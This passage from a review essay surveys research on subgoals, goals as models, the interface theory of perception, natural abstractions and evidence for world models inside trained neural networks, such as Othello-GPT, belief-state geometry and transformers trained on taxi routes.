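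Correa and colleagues score a set of subgoals by the number of steps a person takes plus the time spent planning, averaged over all the trips the person might need to make. The best set has the lowest score. Suppose the post office is eight streets away and there are three ways to go at every corner. A search through every possible route covers 3⁸ = 6,561 routes. If the person uses a café halfway there as a subgoal, they can plan each half separately, and the two searches cover only 2 × 3⁴ = 162 routes. Even if the café is five streets from both the starting point and the post office, the searches cover 2 × 3⁵ = 486 routes, so the person might accept walking two extra streets to reduce planning.

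The benefit depends on how the person plans. Someone who wanders at random until they find the post office would do worse if they had to find the café first, because they might have reached the post office without passing the café.

To test the theory, the researchers asked people to travel around networks of eight places. They chose 30 networks and arranged the places in a circle in random order, so that participants could not infer the network's structure from distances on the screen. After practising, participants chose the places they would use as subgoals. The choices of the 806 people in the analysis fitted the theory better than they fitted two rival theories. One rival is based on finding the parts of a task that allow the shortest description of the best routes, and the other on finding clusters of closely connected places.

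A simpler measure, betweenness centrality, predicted the choices best. It is how often a place lies on the shortest route between two others, and people tended to choose places that scored highly on it. Across all 11,117 possible networks of eight places, this measure closely matched the theory's predictions for one common search method, so people may be using it as a shortcut.

The subgoals participants named were modestly related to the routes they took. When several routes were equally short, participants took one that passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes.

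Finding the ideal answer under this theory takes more work than solving the original task, a problem it shares with Ho and colleagues' theory of which obstacles people notice. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, suggest that learners could do most of this work through practice. They trained neural networks to produce shortest routes, including routes through the 30 networks of places from Correa's experiment. When several routes were equally short, each appeared equally often in training. The trained models still favoured routes through places with high betweenness centrality, even on trips they had not seen before. Models trained to produce random routes, or routes that visit every place once, did not develop this preference.

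The effect was small, partly because the measures Li and McClelland compared often favour the same routes. It was strongest early in training, when it also caused mistakes. The models sent some routes through central places that were not on the way. The experiment shows that a preference for good subgoals can develop without anyone calculating it. It doesn't show that the models plan in levels, since a preference between whole routes requires no subgoals.

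Subgoals can also reduce what an agent has to perceive. *A space of goals* (2022) discusses "aiming off", a technique that mountaineers use in poor visibility. Suppose a walker in fog needs to find a bridge over a river. If they walk straight towards it and reach an empty stretch of bank, they won't know which way to turn. A walker who aims well upstream knows to follow the bank downstream. They can easily tell when they have met the subgoal of reaching the river, and they no longer need to know their exact position.

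*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) proposes an AI agent that breaks goals into subgoals and uses a separately trained world model to simulate the results of its decisions. It argues that a real agent should contain the goal hierarchy and world model itself instead of depending on software that engineers build around it. The proposal is not evidence of how trained agents divide their models.

### Goals as models of how the world should be

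At each of Powers's levels, the regulator compares a perception with a target, so both have to be in the same terms. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), AI researcher Richard Ngo extends this idea to goals in general. He suggests that a goal is the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. It then makes sense to speak of the distance between the agent's world model and its goal, and of moving closer to the goal.

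The usual alternative is a utility function, which gives every possible state or history of the world a number. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". An architect with a vision of a great cathedral knows in detail how the parts should fit together, but might be unable to score every other building, or to say what chance of one cathedral would be worth a given chance of another. The architect can still notice flaws in the current design and improve it, much as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

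Ngo thinks this works best close to the goal. The head of a company can steer it, but a school student who wants to run one someday must first choose between very different plans. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by trying to maintain an identity, such as being a good or successful person, which would make the outermost level of the hierarchy a kind of steering too. When a reader asked where identities come from, one reply was that people adopt those that fit their earlier identities, and that this process ultimately traces back to rewards in the brain.

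Ngo calls the proposal "a fairly inchoate idea", partly because "I don't actually know what a world-model is". Ngo dislikes defining a world model as something that generates predictions, which seems like defining a parliament as something that generates laws. The interesting question is how a single prediction comes from many partial models that disagree with one another.

Ngo says that world models and goal-models both predict observations and actions, and differ mainly in emphasis. But when either one conflicts with what the agent observes, the agent has to treat them in opposite ways. Suppose the robot's camera shows that the door is closed. If its world model represents the door as open, the robot should correct the model, but if its goal-model does, the robot should leave the model alone and open the door. An agent that confused the two might change its goal instead of acting, like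 the hungry animal in the dark room that learns to expect hunger.

A reader of the essay pointed out that a simple version of the idea already exists. A decision transformer is a program that learns to predict recorded behaviour, such as the moves people make in video games. If its input specifies that the player eventually wins, it produces moves that such a player would be likely to make. This works fairly well, but the program can't distinguish what causes a win from what merely accompanies one. Suppose delivery robots switch on their headlights at night, when the corridors are empty and every trip is quick. If a program trained on their records is given an input that specifies a quick trip, it might switch on a robot's headlights at noon.

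## Whether agents with different goals come to represent the same things, from 2010

If an agent's goals and skills determine which distinctions it makes, agents with different goals might represent the same surroundings in completely different ways. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, makes the stronger claim that an animal's perception reflects only what matters for its survival and reproduction, and almost never resembles the world.

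### Perception as an interface

Hoffman calls this the interface theory of perception. A file may appear on a computer's desktop as a blue rectangle, but there is no blue rectangle inside the computer, and the icon is useful partly because it hides the circuitry. *Objects of consciousness*, by Hoffman and Chetan Prakash, applies the comparison to a lion. Something in the world causes an animal to see a lion, but that thing "almost surely doesn't resemble a lion".

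*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the theory with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools, where they hatch best at an intermediate salinity. Suppose the frog can see each pool only as red or green. The payoffs below are Berke and colleagues' example for a resource that comes in 11 amounts.

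| Salinity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for laying eggs | 0 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Perception tuned to payoff | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green | red | red | red |
| Perception tuned to salinity | red | red | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green | green |

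A frog whose perception is tuned to payoff sees the freshest and saltiest pools as the same. If every salinity is equally common, this frog averages 17.6 points by choosing pools that look green. A frog whose perception is tuned to salinity also does best by choosing green, but averages only 11. In 2010 Mark, Marion and Hoffman published simulations of evolution in which payoff-tuned perception consistently drove out accurate perception.

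### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

In 2021 Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues published a proof they called "fitness beats truth". *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes it as a contest between two animals. The truth-first animal works out the most probable state of the world from what it senses, then acts as if that state were certain. The fitness-first animal chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff.

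Suppose each frog has to choose between a pool with a strong smell and one with a faint smell:

| Smell | Possible salinities | Payoff at the likeliest salinity | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6 (40%), 1 (30%), 11 (30%) | 20 | 8 |
| Faint | 4 (60%), 8 (40%) | 15 | 15 |

The truth-first frog assumes the strong-smelling pool has a salinity of 6. It chooses that pool expecting 20 points but gets 8 on average. The fitness-first frog chooses the other pool and gets 15.

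The theorem covers all possible payoffs and all prior probabilities for the state of the world. If an animal can have |X| different perceptions, the probability that the fitness-first strategy drives the other to extinction is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

This is 80% for 11 perceptions and 98% for 101. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* gives the example of Euglena, a single-celled organism whose eyespot allows it only two perceptions. For two perceptions, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing.

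However, the truth-first frog is a weak opponent. It loses because it keeps only the most likely salinity, much as an agent choosing between two doors does badly if it remembers only the tiger's most likely position. The fitness-first frog needs the probability of every salinity to calculate its averages, so it may well use more accurate information about the world than the truth-first frog. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* similarly objects that "fitness needs truth" in some cases, though it allows that an animal can sometimes take a shortcut. The frog could learn from experience that strong smells are worth 8 and faint ones 15, without representing salinity, but those scores would be useful only for laying eggs.

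Another argument for the interface theory relies on counting possible payoffs, not on how an animal reasons. If the 11 salinities have 11 different payoffs, there are 39,916,800 ways to match them up, and the payoffs steadily rise or fall with salinity in only two. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, which defends Hoffman's position, proves that payoffs almost never preserve the order of things in the world, or several other kinds of structure such as symmetries. It concludes that perception shaped by payoffs can't represent these structures either.

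### Many goals and one way of seeing

The frog in Berke and colleagues' example eats fly larvae as well as laying eggs, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. If the payoff for feeding falls in equal steps from 20 at a salinity of 1 to 0 at a salinity of 11, a frog with payoff-tuned perception gets 10 points on average from pools of either colour, so its colour vision doesn't help it find food. A frog with salinity-tuned perception chooses red pools and gets 16. Over both tasks, the payoff-tuned frog is still slightly ahead, with an average of 13.8 points to 13.5. If a third task rewards high salinity in the same way, the salinity-tuned frog averages 14 points and the payoff-tuned frog 12.5.

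Berke and colleagues tested this idea by adapting the simulations that supporters of the interface theory had used. Each simulation started with 1,000 agents that saw each of the 11 amounts as red or green at random. In each of 100 rounds, an agent faced two to 11 amounts, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff for the current task, and chose a resource of that colour. Agents that earned more had more offspring, which inherited their parent's perception, except that each amount's colour had a 0.1% chance of switching. Each simulation lasted 1,500 generations.

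The agents always knew which task they were doing, but they could not change how they saw the resources. Berke and colleagues excluded tasks whose payoffs only rose or only fell with the amount of a resource, because perception tuned to those payoffs would automatically be accurate. They counted perception as accurate if all the amounts that looked red were lower than all the amounts that looked green, or the reverse. Only about 1% of the possible ways of seeing the resources met this standard.

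With a single task, accurate perception became the most common kind in 8% of the simulations, usually because the best amounts happened to be near one end of the range. That share rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

Few animals have 2,000 separate tasks, but in further simulations with only two tasks, accurate perception still usually won if the tasks' payoffs differed enough. It won 10% of the time when the payoffs were nearly identical, 91% of the time when they overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth.

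The two sides still disagree about which payoffs are typical. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* counts all payoff functions equally and argues that anyone who favours some would have to show that natural selection does too. Berke and colleagues assume that similar amounts have similar payoffs. Otherwise, they argue, an animal would have no reason to perceive the amount. Their assumption seems reasonable for salinity, since a pool slightly saltier than a good one is usually fairly good too.

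They also disagree about whether perception could change with an animal's goal. If pools looked different to a frog when it was hungry, the frog could have a separate interface for each task. Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception works this way, because visual illusions persist even when people know about them. But they acknowledge that the issue is controversial and make their conclusion conditional on it. They also accept that the interface theory may be right about animals with very few goals, such as dung beetles.

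The simulations can't test Hoffman's most radical claim, that space and time may be part of the interface, because they assume that the amounts have a real order and show only when perception will preserve it. *Fusions of Consciousness*, a later restatement of Hoffman's view, still maintains that the link between perceiving truth and being fitter is "flatly contradicted by the mathematics of evolution itself".

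### Summaries that different agents could share

While Berke and colleagues considered one perceptual system with many goals, John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is about many agents, which may have little in common. Wentworth argues that most details of one part of the world make no difference far away, and that the rest can be summed up in a few variables. Very different agents should therefore learn the same summaries. For example, the temperature of a small volume of gas helps predict what the gas is like at the other end of the container, but the individual movements of its enormous number of molecules do not.

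Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of this idea precise. A latent is a variable that an agent uses in its model but does not observe directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that the agent can observe. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

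Mediation means that once an agent knows Λ, observing X₁ does not help it predict X₂. Redundancy means that an agent could work out Λ with certainty from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips, X₁ and X₂. Λ is the bias, the coin's probability of landing heads. Mediation holds exactly because the flips don't influence one another, so someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch from seeing the first. Redundancy holds approximately. If the first batch contains 700 heads, the bias is probably within 0.03 of 0.7, and the second batch will probably lead to a similar estimate. The batches need to be large because a single flip would reveal very little about the bias.

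Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about the two batches but uses a different latent, which also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that this latent must contain enough information to work out the first agent's natural latent. The second agent's latent has to include anything the two batches have in common, because otherwise the batches would still be related after the agent had taken the latent into account. That includes the bias, since either batch reveals it. The second agent might store the bias together with the coin's weight, or it might memorise the whole first batch. Either way, what it stored is enough to estimate the bias well.

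Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent, so the first agent's latent must be recoverable from each.

In their own worked example, Carol records only the median of each batch of flips, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. If every bias is equally likely, someone who has seen the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, mostly because of coins that are almost fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

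The theorem requires that the agents already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and agree on how to divide what they observe into those parts. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. Suppose two weather stations each report rain or no rain, and they agree on 80% of days. The only variable that someone could always work out from either report alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the stations agree so often. Wentworth and Lorell expect agents with limited capacity to use natural latents often, because no smaller summary accounts for how the parts are related. They offer this as an intuition, without proof.

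Even where natural latents exist, an agent's goals affect which ones it needs. A gambler who bets on single coin flips at even odds needs to know only which side comes up more often. If the odds vary, the gambler needs to know how biased the coin is. Someone who has bet on the exact order of the first ten flips needs to know the result of each one, and someone who never gambles can ignore the coin. This fits Sotala's view of concepts as tools for getting rewards. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about which summaries are available than as a claim that every agent will learn all of them.

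An agent's senses also limit what it can represent. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular species perceives it. A tick perceives heat gradients and a bat perceives echoes, so their *Umwelten* may overlap only slightly.

### Whether neural networks converge

Researchers can look for shared summaries directly in neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The researchers compare images and text to those shadows because both come from the same world.

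A network represents each item as a list of numbers, and the lists from two networks are not directly comparable. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items each network treats as similar. They gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each item i, they found the k nearest neighbours in both models, N(i) and N′(i), and calculated the share that were the same:

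score = average over all i of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the models share three of an item's ten neighbours, that item scores 0.3. Neighbours chosen at random would score about 0.01.

The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it tended to share with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. But the scores for neighbours shared between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

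Huh and colleagues' main explanation resembles Berke and colleagues' result. As the number of tasks grows, fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so networks that can do more tasks should have less room to differ. Larger networks may also be better at finding the best representation, and may favour simple ones. Huh and colleagues recognised that this reasoning does not cover systems built for a single purpose, such as keeping a car in its lane, because such systems might do better with a short cut. A network also cannot learn what its data leave out, and it is hard to see how a photograph could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

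Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network's size can inflate measures of similarity. Wider networks use more numbers to represent each item, which raises some scores even when the data are unrelated. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so more layers mean more chances of a good match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

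To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that the captions no longer belonged to the images. They found a threshold τ that the shuffled data exceeded no more than 5% of the time, then rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

For example, a score of 0.37 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.1. The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The more capable models were more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

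Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only locally. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that the local measure compared which items were related, while the global ones compared numerical similarities. They devised a global measure that connects all of a model's items using the set of links with the shortest total length, then counts how many links two models share, ignoring the links' lengths. This overlap also tended to grow with the models' capacity, even after correction. The trend weakened both locally and globally when the lengths had to match as well.

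A more serious problem with the original evidence is that 1,024 items is a small collection. The nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car might be almost any other car, because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

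The score for images and text held steady only when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. Vision and language models therefore seem to represent the same broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Missing detail in the captions explains part of the gap, but lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words brought little further improvement. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models with higher scores on reasoning tests matched vision models less closely than the earlier trend between ability and matching predicted.

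Agreement between two models also doesn't establish what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light, the state could represent dogs or anything that looks like a dog under those conditions. Finding the same pattern in a second system doesn't show which. Landau and Keren suggest examining what a representation does for a system in a particular task.

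Most of this evidence comes from networks that learned from images or text, not from agents pursuing different goals. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two agents that learned to reach the same goal in the same maze. The agents received the same images, and their networks were identical except for the output layers. One agent used DQN, a form of Q-learning, and the other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the policy directly.

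Both agents solved the maze, but they grouped places in it differently. The DQN agent gave similar representations to places in equivalent positions, such as matching junctions on different branches. In this maze, those places also have the same value. The PPO agent gave similar representations to places with the same best action. The groupings are very different, since only 5% of pairs of places with the same best action were in equivalent positions.

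Halvagal and colleagues then trained an agent that estimated values, as DQN does, but gathered experience the way PPO does. It grouped places as the DQN agent had, which suggests that the difference came from what each agent was learning to calculate. Agents with the same goal and senses can therefore form different representations. On a selection of Atari games, methods that grouped situations by the structure of the environment transferred better to new tasks than methods that grouped them by action.

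## World models found inside trained networks, from 2022

Researchers can inspect a neural network's activity, so they can compare how two agents group the places in a maze. At every step, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can use these to find which distinctions the network makes, including some that its behaviour would not reveal.

### Probes and interventions

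Suppose a neural network controls the delivery robot, and we want to know whether the network represents which fork the robot has reached. We record the activations on thousands of trips, label each record "north" or "south", and train a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict the label. For each label, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the label with the higher total. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can detect more complicated patterns. If the probe is accurate on new trips, the activations contain information about the fork.

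A probe's success alone proves little, because a probe could also succeed on a network that simply stored every camera image, by learning to detect the red door itself. Researchers therefore train the same probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw observations, and check that it does worse. Even if it does, the information may have no effect on what the network does. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the same activations can support several different descriptions of the state, and a probe can't be used to tell which one the network uses.

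We can test whether the robot uses this information by intervening. At the south fork, we change the activations until the probe reads "north", leave the camera image alone and watch which way the robot turns. If it is heading for the mail room and now turns left, the information affects its behaviour. The activations count as a representation of the fork only if they pass both the probe test and the intervention test.

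### The Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a network that continued games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It received only lists of moves, without the rules or the fact that the squares form a grid.

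After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The model had not simply memorised games. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Knowing which squares are occupied, and by which colour, helps a network predict legal moves. Nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of the squares at the best layer, compared with at least 25% for a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then changed the network's activations to alter its representation of one square, and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12 per position. It worked just as well for boards that no legal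 game could produce.

Linear probes had failed to recover the board state accurately, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the labels. The probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network represents them as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is. Linear probes worked once the labels were changed to match. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and found that they learned very similar representations of the board.

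The network has to update its internal board after every move, so it works out what a move does once a player has made it. Its training did not require it to do this beforehand to choose between moves.

### Belief states in transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from sources that, unlike Othello, have states an observer can't see directly. One source had three hidden states and produced the letters A, B and C. An ideal observer's belief state gives a probability for each hidden state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each sequence of letters leads to one point, and together the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

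The researchers calculated this pattern from theory, then used linear regression to convert the network's 64 activations into positions in the triangle. The same fractal appeared and became clearer as training went on. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre, so it could not have produced the fractal by itself.

Another source produced bits in groups of three. The first two were random, and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. Remembering the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it does help predict the third. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31).

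Training on the next symbol can therefore lead a network to keep distinctions that matter only for later symbols. Shalizi and Crutchfield's work implies that a network with a running memory must keep them to predict as well as possible. It is less clear whether a transformer must, since it can look back at earlier symbols. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the belief states, so their experiments don't show that the network uses them to update its beliefs. Their sources were also small, with three to five hidden states.

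### Plans in an agent trained without a model

These networks only predicted sequences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned from rewards to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps. Unlike MuZero, the agent had no component designed to predict what its actions would do, but it ran three rounds of computation before each move.

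For every square, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Probes given the agent's activations did far better than probes given the board. Combined across all squares, the predictions from the agent's activations usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

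The routes also changed in ways that resemble planning. They grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some examples the agent abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans found with the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as "never" and the start of the long one with the correct direction. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with around 30% for random changes of similar size. Making it push a box the long way worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

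An agent can therefore learn to predict some results of its actions even if nobody trains it to predict. But the probes detect only the plan the agent currently favours, and the evidence that the agent evaluates other plans comes mostly from examples. A world model in the strict sense would also predict the results of moves the agent isn't planning to make.

### Valid directions from an incoherent map

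In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that common tests can give a network far too high a score. They imagined a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

Their own tests look at continuations further ahead, checking whether a network allows the same ones after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and different ones after routes that lead to different situations. This criterion is close to the definition of a causal state, applied to what a network accepts as possible.

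"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024) describes transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and a probe could read the taxi's position from the network with 91% accuracy. Yet when two partial routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the network allowed the same continuations for both in only 10% of cases. A network trained on random walks did so in 50% of cases.

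The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they instead added random errors to correct directions, at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The problem had practical consequences when the shortest-route network had to handle detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Replacing 10% of turns lowered it to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced.

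The gap matches the training, since a network trained only on the best routes can manage with something like Tolman's narrow maps. The same contrast appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed the new tests, while one trained on championship games did badly on them and failed as soon as the researchers forced it off its usual moves. However, the championship network was trained on about 140,000 games at most and the other on 20 million, so the amount of data may also have mattered.

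### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations inside the random-walk network and found a much better map. Using the average activations for each intersection, they could recognise 99.6% of intersections at least nine times out of ten.

The researchers also changed the network's representation of the taxi's position when the taxi was one move from its destination, replacing it with another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the turn that would have been correct from the false position. In another test, they activated the representation of an intersection and gave the network a move. For 77% of streets, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most. This is good evidence of a world model in the strict sense,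 because the network predicted the result of an action.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad directions to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. When the pattern for the taxi's current intersection is weak, the pattern for another intersection can interfere, and the network proposes a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the map-drawing test.

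Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with frequent detours from 63% to 72%. That supports the explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

The networks trained on shortest routes really did lack a good map:

| Training | Intersections reliably recognised | Street connections recovered | Success with frequent detours |
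|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| The same, also predicting its next internal state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

Even the shortest-route networks represented the direction of the destination, and changing that representation changed where they went. They had learned the part of the task that their training emphasised. But the random-walk data contained about 31 times as many routes as the shortest-route data, so the type of route may not explain the whole difference between the networks.

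The last row uses a training method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). The method helped most with learning the streets, as expected, since the streets determine which intersection follows each turn. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a network to predict several turns ahead also helped it treat different routes to the same situation alike.

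Ordinary training, which rewards a network only for predicting the next turn, also affects the map. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns. For 91% of intersections, the representation was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. Confusing two intersections in the same group does no immediate harm, because the same turns are legal at both.

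In 2025, Vafa and colleagues reported a similar pattern for Othello. When they trained a network further to reproduce the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. These errors would not hurt the network's performance on its original task, at least for the next move, but they would matter for judging who was winning.

### Orbits without the force law

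The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits discovers the law behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Next, they trained it further to report the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them.

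The network's forces were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

The network could predict orbits without representing forces. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses before Newton explained why, and a network given a long record of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue it. The test also measures what a network learns easily from new examples, so a network that fails may still contain something relevant to force.

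Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. It never learned this well, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or forces. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable, their network learned to fit ellipses.

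They then limited how far back it could look. If a network has only the two latest positions, it can't fit a whole ellipse. For short time steps, physics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so the network needs something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues found representations of force under this restriction, but representations of the ellipse when the network received a long record. The goal was the same in both cases, so what a network represents also depends on which shortcuts its inputs allow. However, Liu and colleagues simplified the orbits by giving every sun the same gravitational pull, which made the law easier to find.

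### One world and seven tasks

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on questions about the same 5,075 cities to isolate the effect of the task. The networks received code names and answers, but never the cities' coordinates. The tasks included finding the distance between two cities, finding an angle, and determining whether two lines between cities crossed.

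Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. Training on distance questions produced thread-like structures, training on angle questions produced a curved sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. A linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these networks. The probe alone would not have revealed the differences between them, which lay in directions of activation space that it ignored.

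Training each network on two or three tasks made the networks more alike, even when they were trained on entirely different tasks. Their average similarity reached about 0.85 out of 1 in most of the layers Park compared. When one network learned all seven tasks, a map of the world was visible in its activations without a probe. These results support the idea that fewer representations will work as the number of tasks grows, and they do so more directly than the evidence Huh and colleagues had.

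Although the tasks shared a map, learning from one did not always carry over to the others. Park added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on one type of question about them. Training on angle questions let the network use the new cities in the other tasks too, whereas training on distance questions let it use them only for distances.

### A language model in a grid world

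Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a text picture of a grid with walls and a goal, wrote out its reasoning and then chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

Before the model began reasoning, a nonlinear probe could identify the contents of about 70% of the squares, and up to 75.7% for one grid size. It identified the model's own position and the goal most clearly, though imprecisely, and was less reliable about walls. The probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two squares away.

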